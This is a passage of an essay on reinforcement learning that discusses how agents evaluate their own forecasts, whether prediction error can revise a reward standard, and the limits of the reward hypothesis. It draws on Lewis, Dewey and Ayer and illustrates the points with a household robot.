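The researchers then averaged the forecasts over 150 occasions when the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, so that the wall was on its right. In the version with good features, touch-right rose as the wall came round to that side. In the copying version, touch-right rose while the wall was still straight ahead, and touch-left rose too, although there was nothing on the left. These faulty forecasts had only a slightly higher RUPEE than the good ones. The researchers could see the fault because they knew where the walls were, but an agent in a more complex environment would not have that information.

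Nobody would seriously forecast walls from a constant, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. It does show that RUPEE can miss even a gross failure. The agent could have caught this one by turning left, reaching out and comparing the result with its forecast, but RUPEE is meant to save the agent the time such tests take.

### Which states should count

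The results of direct tests also depend on where the agent makes them. If the agent can stand on any of the pen's 900 squares and face four ways, it has 3,600 possible situations, and a wall is within reach in only 120 of them. A fixed forecast of "nothing there" is right in 29 out of 30 situations overall, but wrong in all 120 where a wall is within reach.

Kearney and Pilarski connect this problem to a thought experiment that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A driver looks at a barn and correctly believes it is a barn, but the district is full of barn façades that look the same from the road, and the driver would have taken any of them for a barn too. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because the belief could so easily have been false. The driver's way of recognizing barns is unreliable in this district, but it works very well in the country as a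 whole, where façades are rare.

Kearney and Pilarski argue that an agent's forecast can be accurate without being knowledge. A forecaster that produces random numbers will occasionally be exactly right, so one success is not enough. A real robot cannot test its forecasts in every state. A forecast has a definite accuracy over any smaller set of states, but nothing in the world determines which set is the right one to use. They conclude that accuracy is evidence for knowledge but cannot justify a belief by itself.

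Counting only the states an agent will actually meet is difficult because those states depend on what it does later. A robot that wanders at random while learning may later spend its days doing housework. RUPEE takes a similar approach by giving more weight to states the agent visits often, but frequency is a poor guide to importance. A household robot could predict that its battery gauge will stay where it is. This prediction is nearly right on almost every step, but it gives no warning before the charge drops below 20 per cent.

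The agent can at least keep track of where it has evidence. *Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) proposes extra general value functions that forecast how often the agent visits a state, how large its errors are there and how much the signal varies. In the paper's illustration, a robot on a three-by-three grid predicts the colours of the surrounding walls, and it tends to move up and left. In the upper-left corner, it can trust its forecast for the left wall because it has been there often and its errors are small. Its errors for the upper wall remain large, despite just as many visits, because that wall keeps changing colour. A robot could learn from these measures that it had hardly ever tested its battery forecast at low charge, but not that low charge was worth testing.

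### Looking at the features instead

Kearney and colleagues suggest that an agent should examine how it learns a forecast as well as how far off the forecast is. Their method gives every feature its own step size. If successive corrections to a feature's weight go in the same direction, the step size grows, because one larger correction could have replaced them. If the corrections keep reversing, the step size shrinks. When a feature has a large weight and a small step size, the forecast depends on it and its weight has settled, so they score a forecast by dividing the absolute value of each weight by its step size and averaging the results.

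In the Minecraft pen, this score separated the touch forecast that copied from the one that anticipated, but step sizes alone did not. In the next layer, the step sizes of forecasts built on copying stayed around 0.25 throughout, while the step sizes of the good forecasts shrank as the agent learned.

Kearney (2023) found in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* that an agent could also use step sizes to detect sensor damage without outside help. In recordings from a robotic arm with 108 sensor signals, Kearney replaced four elbow signals with noise, as if those sensors had broken. The average step size for forecasts of those signals fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037. When Kearney instead made the four signals nearly constant, as if the sensors were stuck, the largest step sizes roughly doubled.

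There is less evidence for the feature score itself, and it comes from one pen and a deliberately impaired estimator. The score also doesn't measure whether a prediction is worth making. An agent could have excellent features for forecasting the flicker of a ceiling lamp even if the flicker isn't worth forecasting.

### Letting the agent choose what to predict

*General Value Function Networks* left the problem of choosing predictions largely to future work. Several later methods choose them by their effect on a task. In *What Should I Know?* (Kearney, Koop and colleagues, 2022), an agent adjusts what it predicts while it learns. It uses its predictions as extra inputs when it estimates the reward each action will bring. When that estimate is wrong, the method calculates how small changes to each prediction's cumulant or policy would have changed the error, then adjusts them to reduce it.

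The first test used Monsoon World, a simulated farm with two seasons that the agent cannot see. The agent earns a reward of 1 for watering in a drought or not watering in a monsoon, and nothing otherwise. An agent that used only its current observations did no better than chance. With two forecasts it chose itself, the agent did about as well as one that received the season as an input. One run in 30 failed, and the forecasts in that run did not follow the seasons.

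Their other test, Frost Hollow, is harder. The agent collects heat by standing next to a fire and earns a reward of 1 for every 12 units. A wind regularly takes all its heat unless it has already moved to shelter. The researchers counted the reward over the last 1,000 steps, where the maximum was 50:

| Agent's extra input | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| A forecast of the wind, chosen by experts | 3.3 |
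| A forecast the agent chose | 18.7 |

The agent's own forecast was mostly about its accumulated heat, which is relevant to both the reward and the wind. The experts' forecast had worked well in an earlier study with a simpler learner. How useful a forecast is therefore depends on the agent using it as well as on the world.

In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, the agent doesn't consult the answers when it acts, but learning to answer the questions shapes its internal representation. The paper reports that the discovered questions alone could train a representation good enough for the main task. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project in which a machine searched for the learning rule itself, including what the agent should predict. The resulting predictions captured upcoming large rewards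 and how random the agent's choices were about to become.

A theoretical result also favours scoring by use. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that learn how to sort situations under labels. If an agent picks the labels that best predict one another, its losses compared with the best policy can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The losses grow much more slowly if it picks labels by how well they capture the value of its actions. With the first method, an agent could put every situation under the same label and always predict the next label without learning anything.

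### Useful for what

In most of these methods, a forecast is useful if it helps the agent obtain reward. Sherstan and colleagues write that an agent's general value functions are "only useful to the extent that they help with reward maximization". The reward is not one of the agent's forecasts. Suppose the farm in Monsoon World gave a reward of 1 for every step without watering, whether or not the crops grew. The agent's forecast of when watering will make the crops grow would be just as accurate, but the agent would have no use for it.

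Once the reward is fixed, the agent can test whether a forecast is useful by acting with and without it and comparing the total rewards, as the researchers did in Frost Hollow. But Kearney and colleagues' method chooses forecasts by how much they reduce the error in the agent's reward estimates, rather than by how much reward they bring in. That is another measure of accuracy, applied to a signal that the designers picked. An agent in Frost Hollow that never earned any reward could estimate a reward of zero and have no error.

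A forecast can also be useful for making other forecasts, as touch is for touch-left, but the agent then needs a reason to predict touch-left. Curiosity doesn't remove the need for a standard either. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) uses random prediction questions to avoid having to choose good ones, but the agent's designers still chose to reward it for actions that lead to uncertain outcomes.

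Some forecasts can be compared without deciding how much weight to give each state. If one forecast is at least as accurate as another in every state, and more accurate in some, it scores at least as well under any weighting. Comparing the copying and anticipating estimators does require a weighting, because one is more accurate in the middle of the pulse and the other at its edges. An agent that needs to brake before a collision should keep the anticipating estimator, but one that only logs how long each contact lasts might do better with the copying one.

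## Estimated value and the standard behind it

Experience can correct an agent's estimates of future reward, but it is much less clear that experience can correct the choice of what to reward. For example, an agent that gets better at predicting collisions does not thereby learn whether to avoid them.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. If the robot keeps searching when its battery is low, the battery may run out and the robot will need rescuing. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue earns a reward of -3. Suppose a search finds two cans if the battery lasts and none if it doesn't. The robot first estimates the battery will last 80 per cent of the time, then learns that the true figure is 50 per cent.

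| | Chance the battery lasts | Cost of a rescue | Expected immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 |
| After more experience | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |
| After the designers cut the penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The robot moved from the first row to the second through experience, but only its designers could move it to the third. It may need experience to find out that a rescue gives a reward of −3, but it then learns only what the designers chose, not whether they chose well. The chapter treats the calculation of reward as external to the agent, however much the agent knows about it, because the agent must not be able to change its task at will.

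The household robot, which has a commitment to keep its battery above 20 per cent, is in the same position. Suppose it predicts that a detour past the back door will use 5 points of charge, and the gauge falls by 12. With a step size of 0.5, it raises its forecast to 8.5. It also learns that the detour takes the gauge below 20 on three trips out of ten. If its makers attached a penalty of 10 to this, the correct forecast of the penalty is −3. The error is then −7 when the gauge drops below 20 and +3 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0. A robot that keeps taking the detour therefore breaks its commitment on three trips out of ten and gets no net correction. If it broke the commitment on every trip and predicted the full penalty, it would make no errors.

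A second robot with no penalty for a low battery could learn the same facts about the detour but would have no reason to avoid it. None of its prediction errors would show that a low battery is bad.

### The argument and its premises

The general argument has two premises:

1. A prediction error revises a forecast of a signal.
2. Choosing which signal to maximize is not a forecast of that signal.

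Therefore, prediction error alone cannot revise the choice.

The conclusion follows only if errors revise only forecasts, and a programmer can easily build an agent whose errors revise more than that. In the Monsoon World experiment, errors in the agent's reward estimates changed which signals it predicted. A programmer could let errors change the reward too, for example by having the agent adopt whichever reward it predicts best. The agent might then settle on a reward that is always zero, which it can predict perfectly. Its errors would have changed its reward, but only because the programmer had decided to favour predictable rewards. That decision is itself a standard, and the errors don't test it. The argument therefore holds only as a claim about what errors can do alone, without such a standard.

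The second premise is compatible with the fact that people often choose what to pursue by making forecasts. Someone who takes up running because they expect to enjoy it is forecasting how much enjoyment running will bring, but they already wanted enjoyment.

It can be hard to tell whether a forecast or a standard is at fault. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* describes an agent that earned 1 for each of 22 achievements and gained or lost 0.1 with each point of health. Walking into lava ended the episode without a penalty, and the trained agent did so in 69 per cent of 10,000 test episodes. With a discount of 0.99, losing a point of health and regaining it ten steps later is worth about −0.01, so staying alive can have a negative value when few achievements remain. The researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, and the agent stopped walking into lava.

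Some of the agent's earlier deaths were probably mistakes even by the old standard. With the penalty, the agent also collected the diamond more often, and the diamond was worth 1 under the old rewards too. Better value estimates might have prevented those deaths, so the badly chosen standard was probably not the only problem.

### When the reward is evidence of something else

Sutton and Barto's chapter describes reward as the designer's way of telling the agent what to achieve. In a thought experiment from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), Alice first has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and then constructs a reward function to convey it. If the reward is a message about the task, it may be wrong, and Bob could treat it as evidence of what the task is.

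Suppose the household robot's makers wanted the battery to last five years, and chose the 20 per cent limit because they believed deeper discharges would wear it out. If the battery holds its charge just as well after many dips to 15 per cent, that is evidence against the limit. The robot might also be unsure how much a low battery harms the resident. It gives equal probability to a harm of 3 and a harm of 30, and expects a complaint with probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. One complaint raises the probability of the greater harm to 0.75, and the expected harm from 16.5 to 23.25.

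In both cases, the number that observation revised was a forecast about the battery's life or the resident's wishes, although it looked like part of the standard. The complaint gives the robot no reason to care about those wishes. A robot built to annoy the resident would revise the number in the same way after the complaint, and then run its battery down more often. The same argument applies to whatever the number was meant to serve, which may itself serve a further standard. Philosophers disagree about whether experience can test the last standard in such a chain.

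When someone designs a robot's reward, the number they enter may contain a factual guess. The robot can check that guess only if it also has information about what the number is for.

### The reward hypothesis

So far, the standard has been a reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that all goals amount to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) names it as one of the field's three dogmas.

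Reward numbers have no meaning in isolation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language and argues that they express preferences between policies. Doubling every reward doubles every value estimate but doesn't change the preferences, so a change to the reward function doesn't always change the standard. Some less obvious changes also preserve the preferences. Suppose a designer gives a robot an extra point for each step toward its dock. The robot could then collect points forever by rolling back and forth. If the designer also takes away a point for each step back, the round trip earns no extra points (ignoring discounting), and the bonus no longer gives the robot a reason to act differently.

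The five axioms that Bowling and colleagues found necessary and sufficient for the hypothesis each rule out some goals.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are ranked or tied | Refusing to compare the resident's privacy with their safety |
| Transitivity | No cycles of preference | Preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one never reverses their order | A quota on expected power use |
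| Continuity | A middling prospect is exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one | Accepting no risk of injury, however small, for a cleaner floor |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A first step multiplies the preference between what could follow by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting variety, so that the best next job depends on the last one |

The fourth row rules out absolute priorities. For example, an AI might prefer a clean floor to a dirty one but give avoiding injury absolute priority over cleanliness. It would rank any gamble with a chance of injury below the dirty floor, and a certainty of the clean floor above it, so no gamble between the clean floor and an injury would be exactly as good as the dirty floor.

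The fifth axiom allows utility to be split into a reward for the first step and a discounted remainder, with a discount that may vary from step to step. When two histories begin with the same step, that step's reward cancels, so their utilities differ by the discount times the difference between the utilities of their continuations. The first step can therefore make the choice of continuation matter less, or not at all, but it can't reverse the preference.

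With only the first four axioms, the designer can still define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the whole history. But the agent may need to remember everything that has happened to calculate this reward. The fifth axiom guarantees a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, which researchers call a Markov reward.

Psychologists have found many ways people violate the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuit of their goals is a separate matter from whether the goals can be stated rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves open whether people's actual goals satisfy the axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from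 the one the hypothesis was meant to capture.

### One room vacuumed, the other mopped

Abel and colleagues' simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions. A policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. For example, suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and either vacuums or mops on each visit. The resident wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which.

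Suppose the reward depends only on the current room and action. Let a and b be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen, and c and d the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the hall.

| Plan | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen, mop the hall | a + d | Yes |
| Mop the kitchen, vacuum the hall | b + c | Yes |
| Vacuum both | a + c | No |
| Mop both | b + d | No |

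The rewards for the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable plans. The designer therefore can't pick numbers that make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the hall's rewards by the same factor in every row.

These preferences break the fifth axiom because mopping the hall is better than vacuuming it after the robot vacuums the kitchen, but worse after it mops the kitchen. The designer can solve this by including the last action in the robot's state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot does something different from last time. The robot could also work toward "always move in the same direction", another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, if its state included the direction of its last move.

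Now suppose the resident only wants the robot to vacuum at least one of the two rooms. A reward of 1 for vacuuming a room and 0 for mopping it makes all three acceptable plans better than mopping both. But it also makes vacuuming both rooms better than vacuuming one, so the robot will always vacuum both, which the resident never asked for. If each action in each room has its own fixed reward, the three acceptable plans can't tie for best unless mopping both rooms ties with them.

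Such tasks are not rare, at least in small artificial worlds. Abel and colleagues randomly chose sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so these results don't show how often a real designer will face this problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, provided the designer has a complete model of the environment.

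Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a suitable collection of rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. In the cleaning example, one could score vacuuming and mopping separately and require a minimum of each, but the robot would then no longer be maximizing a single sum.

### Commitments as predicted sums

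A designer can put the battery commitment into the reward by attaching a penalty, but the robot will then treat the commitment as something it can trade for a large enough gain. With a penalty of 10 and a three in ten chance of a low battery, the robot will take the detour whenever it gains more than 3. Raising the penalty to 100 only raises that threshold to 30.

Alternatively, the robot can keep a separate forecast of the chance that its battery will fall below 20 per cent, and rule out any plan for which that chance exceeds one in a hundred. As with the power quota, there may then be no single reward function that ranks plans the same way. But the robot can still test its forecast in the usual way. Although the results about reward limit how commitments can be combined into one number, an agent can predict whether it will keep each commitment if it observes the relevant signals and remembers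 enough of its history.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is harder to fix. It includes a state that the agent never reaches, and the only acceptable policy specifies what the agent would do there. Suppose the household robot can't get into the cellar, but the resident wants a robot that wouldn't break the jars there if it could. A robot that would break the jars has the same histories as one that wouldn't, so both receive the same return under any reward on those histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that goals concern outcomes. The resident might reasonably reject that assumption, since the robot could get in if somebody left the cellar door open.

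A reward function that expresses a commitment in one house may fail to express it in another. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. So a manufacturer that ships the same rewards to every home can't assume they will express the same commitment everywhere.

### Values in the way an agent divides the world

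All of this places an agent's standard in its reward function, or at least in its preferences. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that for people and other animals, some of it lies in the state space, the division of the world into a manageable number of states and options that an agent needs before it can plan. On this view, a state space can contain values the agent no longer has in any explicit form.

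The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. According to Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent, in that she values a secular life but still values parts of her religious one.

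One could reply that the way an agent divides the world only reflects its values, and Aronowitz accepts this for some designed agents. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes quickly. The engineer can score each candidate state space by how well the robot's plans turn out with it, subtract a penalty for the computation it requires, and pick the one with the highest score. A robot that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, while one that only walks the maze could use a flat map. Someone who saw only the two state spaces could guess which robot was which, but the engineer started with each robot's reward and chose the state space to suit it.

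Human state spaces, by contrast, depend on habit, culture and general features of perception as well as on current rewards. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. People also tend to keep old categories when their values change, because rebuilding them each time would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that these categories are part of what a person values.

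The first half of this argument has better evidence than the second. The experiment suggests that people divide events in ways their current rewards don't explain, but French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz found no direct studies of whether past values persist in the way people divide possibilities, and relies on general findings about memory. One could also say that Masha has a habit of thought she hasn't changed yet. Aronowitz calls it a value because it systematically affects Masha's choices and makes sense given what she used to care about. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much one wants the word "value" to explain.

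The argument excludes ideal agents, whose choices need not depend on how they divide the possibilities. It could apply to a robot that learns its own state space and keeps it when its makers change the reward. Suppose the household robot first learned to avoid carpets, and its makers later gave it a reward that penalizes noise but not driving on carpets. If it still sorts routes only by whether they cross a carpet, it may choose a noisy route and wake the resident, which an engineer who read only the reward function would not expect.

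It also complicates the argument from prediction error. Errors can change how a learning agent divides the world into categories, so on Aronowitz's view they can change some of its values without changing its reward. Aronowitz's example is Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does, and gradually picks up his brother's categories. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid a reason, though not a decisive one, to start caring about birds. But the reason comes from a requirement that his values be coherent, and Zaid could meet it equally well by dropping his brother's categories.

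## Whether experience can test the standard itself

Philosophers debated whether experience can test values long before anyone built a learning agent. C. I. Lewis and John Dewey, two American pragmatists of the early twentieth century, held that value judgments imply predictions, so people can check them by acting and seeing what happens. A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher who wanted to rid philosophy of untestable claims, held that moral statements imply no predictions. All three accepted that new facts can change what people pursue, but they disagreed about whether anything is left to test once people agree on the facts.

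### Given S, if A, then E

Lewis set out his mature view in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* (2007) explains, he divided empirical statements into three kinds:

- An *expressive statement* describes how things seem at the moment, such as "I seem to see a doorknob". The speaker may be lying but cannot be mistaken.
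- A *terminating judgment* predicts the result of an action. It has the form "given S, if A, then E", where S is what the person senses now, A is an action and E is the experience that would follow. For instance, someone who seems to see a doorknob, and seems to reach out and grasp it, will seem to feel something hard and round.
- A *non-terminating judgment* is about the world, such as "there is a doorknob here". It implies endlessly many conditionals about what people would experience if they did various things.

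Lewis wrote the conditional as (S & A) → E. In elementary logic, "if A, then E" is true whenever A is false, so it would be true of any doorknob that nobody grasps. Lewis's arrow instead stands for what he called a real connection, such as a causal one, so the conditional can be false of a doorknob that nobody grasps.

The parts of this conditional roughly match the parts of a general value function. The comparison is an interpretation, not taken from Lewis or from the work on general value functions.

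| Lewis's conditional | General value function |
|---|---|
| S, what the person senses | The state where the forecast starts |
| A, the action | The policy |
| E, the experience that follows | The cumulant, which is 1 when E occurs and 0 otherwise |

If the sum is undiscounted and stops when E occurs or the attempt ends, the value is the probability of E given S and A. A robot might put the chance of feeling something hard and round at 0.95, while Lewis would say only that it is likely. A general value function can also predict totals that no single E describes, such as the number of bumps on the way to the door. Lewis's S, A and E are experiences a person is certain of, while a robot has only sensor readings and motor commands.

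According to the Stanford entry, Lewis thought terminating judgments were decisively falsifiable but not decisively verifiable, because he treated them as general claims that E follows whenever someone does A in circumstances S. One failure refutes such a claim, but no number of successes rules out a later failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* instead describes them as predictions that a person can completely verify by acting. The two descriptions are compatible if the second concerns a single occasion. For example, someone who predicts that grasping this doorknob now will feel a certain way can find out whether it is true by grasping it.

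Judgments about objects are harder to settle because they imply conditionals in which E is only probable. A robot that forecasts success with probability 0.95 learns little from one failure. If the forecast were right, the probability of five or more failures in ten attempts would be about one in 16,000, so that many failures would be strong evidence against the forecast but would not refute it.

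Lewis nevertheless thought that a few tests could make such a judgment practically certain, provided E would be unlikely if the judgment were false. Suppose that reaching for a doorknob produces the expected feeling 95 per cent of the time if the doorknob is there and 1 per cent if it isn't. If the odds start even, one success raises the probability of a doorknob to about 99 per cent, and a second independent success to above 99.9 per cent.

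### Felt goodness as evidence

Lewis applied the same three kinds of statement to value. "This soup tastes good" is expressive. "Another spoonful will taste good" is terminating, and the speaker can test it by eating one. "This is good soup" is non-terminating, because it means that the soup can produce good experiences in the speaker or other people. Lewis held that only experience is good for its own sake, and that "pleasure" was too narrow a word for everything people find good in it.

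The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways an action can disappoint on this view. The expected result may not follow, or it may follow but lack the value the person expected. For example, someone who moves to the country for peace and quiet may find that the house is next to a quarry, or may find that it is quiet and hate the quiet.

On Lewis's theory, hating the quiet after moving to the country corrects only the forecast that quiet would feel good. It doesn't correct the standard that a house is worth having for how it feels to live there. Someone who moved out of a duty to look after an elderly relative would dislike the quiet just as much and might reasonably stay.

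Lewis thought that the value of a life, like that of a symphony, depends on the order and relation of its parts, so it can't be found by adding up the value of separate moments. Nobody experiences a whole life at one moment, so judging it requires memory and expectation, both of which can be wrong. A utility function on whole histories could represent such a standard, but a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action generally could not.

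W. V. Quine doubted that experience supports general claims about what people find good. We can generalize well from past cases when we predict whether something will be green or whether a metal will conduct electricity, but people vary so much in what pleases them that "pleases" is a poor basis for induction. Lewis thought that if such doubts were sound, nobody could ever act on good evidence to improve their own life. His reply works against general scepticism, but Quine's point is largely about how reliable such predictions are. A robot that has cooked for one resident for a year can predict quite well whether that resident will enjoy a soup, but it will probably do worse with a guest.

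Lewis wrote that valuation is always a matter of empirical knowledge, but that what is right and just "can never be determined by empirical facts alone". It also depends on imperatives to be consistent, to care about one's own future, and to follow only rules that would be right for everyone. Lewis regarded these imperatives, which are not predictions, as spelling out a sense of rationality that most people have, and he thought it pointless to argue with anyone who lacked it. He did argue that a sceptic who gives reasons against the imperatives is inconsistent, because giving reasons already relies on them, but this argument doesn't appeal to any observation.

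The limit matters when an action affects more than one person. Lewis proposed assessing its value as if everyone's experiences belonged to a single person. Suppose a plan would give one resident a benefit of 10 and cause another a harm of 6. (How to measure another person's experience is a separate problem.) A single person would accept that exchange for a net gain of 4, but the resident who is harmed may object that someone else gets the benefit, even if both residents agree on the numbers. John Rawls similarly criticized Lewis for confusing impersonality with impartiality.

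### Dewey: try it and see

Dewey went further than Lewis and thought that people should treat all their standards as hypotheses. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter from 1929, he distinguishes what is satisfying from what is satisfactory. People who call a thing satisfactory are not just reporting that someone found it satisfying. They mean that it "will do", which is a prediction about how it will serve in future. Similarly, someone who says that a thing is edible, and not just that it has been eaten, is predicting what will happen to whoever eats it next.

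The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates the method with a person who loves ice cream but can't digest lactose. At first they just eat it. Dewey called this immediate liking prizing, and distinguished it from appraising, which means judging whether the thing is worth liking given its causes and consequences. After several stomach aches, the person compares giving up ice cream, taking pills and buying a lactose-free brand. They predict that they will prefer the lactose-free brand, then try it. The entry roughly summarizes a value judgment as the hypothesis "try it, you'll like it".

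Critics object that this tests only means, because the person wanted enjoyment without pain all along and merely found a better way to get it. Dewey replied that people can't judge an end properly until they know what it takes to reach it. In another of the entry's examples, a walker on the way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, the walker has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. The walker set out with the lake as a fixed end but, after investigating the means of reaching it, decides that it is not worth visiting today.

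A reinforcement learning agent could make the same decision without any change to its reward. If the reward is 5 for reaching the lake and −50 for falling, and the chance of falling is 20 per cent, the expected reward for crossing is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6. The lake was an end only in a loose sense, and the agent changed its estimate of the value of going there. The example would test the standard only if it also changed how much the walker cared about lakes or injuries.

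Dewey accepted that every deliberation has to take something as given, "the brute act of holding something dear". But a person may later question what they now take as given. Dewey also didn't think that people bring a fixed set of priorities to each choice. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may need a suit for job interviews. He has to decide how much style matters for this purpose, and his old priorities don't settle it. After thinking about it, he may come to like stylish clothes more than he did before.

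This change in liking is a problem for the idea that consequences test a value. Someone takes a job evicting tenants, expecting to hate it, and after a year no longer minds. The prediction "try it, you'll like it" has come true. But their earlier reluctance may have been a mistake, or the job may have made them callous, and their satisfaction is compatible with both. Dewey's answer was that people should also appraise character, and ask whether they could approve of someone with such a desire. He described the good as what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. An evictor could use this standard to condemn the change, but a colleague who thought wide sympathies were a weakness would approve of the same change.

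Dewey might say that science is in the same position, because scientists also test each belief while taking others for granted. *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961) quotes his view that valuation judgments do not differ in method from other scientific judgments. He also did not think this required special moral facts. *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010) explains that he took value judgments to be practical judgments about how well a course of action serves a purpose.

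The comparison with science holds for the predictions but not for what counts as success. If the household robot's detour uses more charge than the robot predicted, the prediction was wrong regardless of what anyone wanted. If the detour also wakes the resident, that is a bad result only for an agent that values quiet nights. Dewey explains well how a person can revise any one value by relying on the others. But two people who start with very different values could both follow his method carefully, learn all the same facts and still disagree.

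### Ayer: nothing to test

Ayer explained such a disagreement by saying that neither person had asserted anything. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he proposed that a sentence states a fact only if some observation would be relevant to its truth, and that the only other meaningful statements are tautologies, such as those of logic. Sutton's verification principle concerns what knowledge an AI system can maintain, while Ayer's concerns which sentences have factual meaning.

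Ayer argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only one fact, that the person stole the money. The word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror would. A moral statement may also encourage other people to feel or act in a certain way, but in Ayer's view it can't be true or false.

Ayer distinguished this from the view that a moral statement reports the speaker's feelings, since a psychologist could check such a report and find it false. He rejected that view because people can say without contradiction that they sometimes approve of things that are wrong. He used the same argument against defining "right" as whatever produces the most happiness.

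Ayer thought that people who seem to be arguing about values are really arguing about facts. Each tries to show that the other has misunderstood a motive, overlooked a consequence or missed some special circumstance, and hopes that the other's attitude will then change. It often does, because people from the same society tend to have similar moral training. If the other person accepts all the facts and still disagrees, there is nothing left to say except abuse. Ayer challenged readers to invent an argument about a pure question of value that didn't turn out to concern logic or fact.

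Examples may offer one way to test a standard. Someone might believe that promises are always binding, then hear of a person who can save a drowning child only by breaking a promise to meet a friend. They find that they approve of breaking it, and give up the principle. Ayer could say that they have discovered a fact about their own feelings and noticed that the principle doesn't fit those feelings. Even so, the principle served as a prediction of what they would approve of, and the prediction was wrong. An attitude that covers many cases can therefore contain a prediction that the person who holds it can test.

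### Objections to the verification principle

Ayer did not require factual statements to be conclusively verifiable. Under that requirement, "arsenic is poisonous" would be nonsense, because nobody can examine every case. He also rejected the requirement, which he attributed to Karl Popper, that observation must be able to refute a statement conclusively, because after any failed test one can suppose that the circumstances were not what they seemed. Lewis tried to avoid this problem by stating S, A and E as experiences that people can't be mistaken about.

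Ayer required only that some observation follow from the statement together with other premises, and not from those premises alone. Almost any statement meets this condition. For example, the meaningless sentence "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, the kitchen light is on" together imply that the light is on, but the premise alone does not. "Stealing is wrong" would pass in the same way. Ayer acknowledged that his formula was too simple and later revised it, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version was also far too permissive.

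The verification principle also seems to fail its own test. It isn't obviously a tautology, and no observation would count for or against it. Its defenders can treat it as a rule for using words like "meaningful", and Ayer did describe his criterion as a rule about the significance of language. But people can decline to adopt a rule, so the principle then looks like a standard for good sentences, which its defenders must recommend on grounds other than observation.

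The objection that did most to change philosophers' minds was that statements are not tested against experience one at a time. Roderick Chisholm, another of Lewis's students, raised it against him. If "there is a doorknob here" implied that a person who reached out would feel something hard, no further fact could cancel the implication. But if the person's fingertips are permanently numb, they will feel nothing even though the doorknob is there.

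Lewis answered that the implied conditionals only state probabilities. A feeling of hardness can be likely given a doorknob and unlikely given a doorknob and numb fingers, without contradiction. But as the Stanford entry on Lewis points out, the probability then seems to depend on an assumption that conditions are normal, which is itself a claim about the physical world. Quine concluded that a single statement about an object has no observable consequences of its own. Only a group of statements does, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is false, but not what. He thought that people could in principle even respond by revising their logic.

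The household robot faces the same problem. Suppose it believes that a low battery harms the resident, that the resident notices when the battery is low, and that harm leads to complaints. The battery runs low and no complaint comes. The robot might give up any of the three beliefs, including the belief that a low battery harms the resident, which looked like part of its standard.

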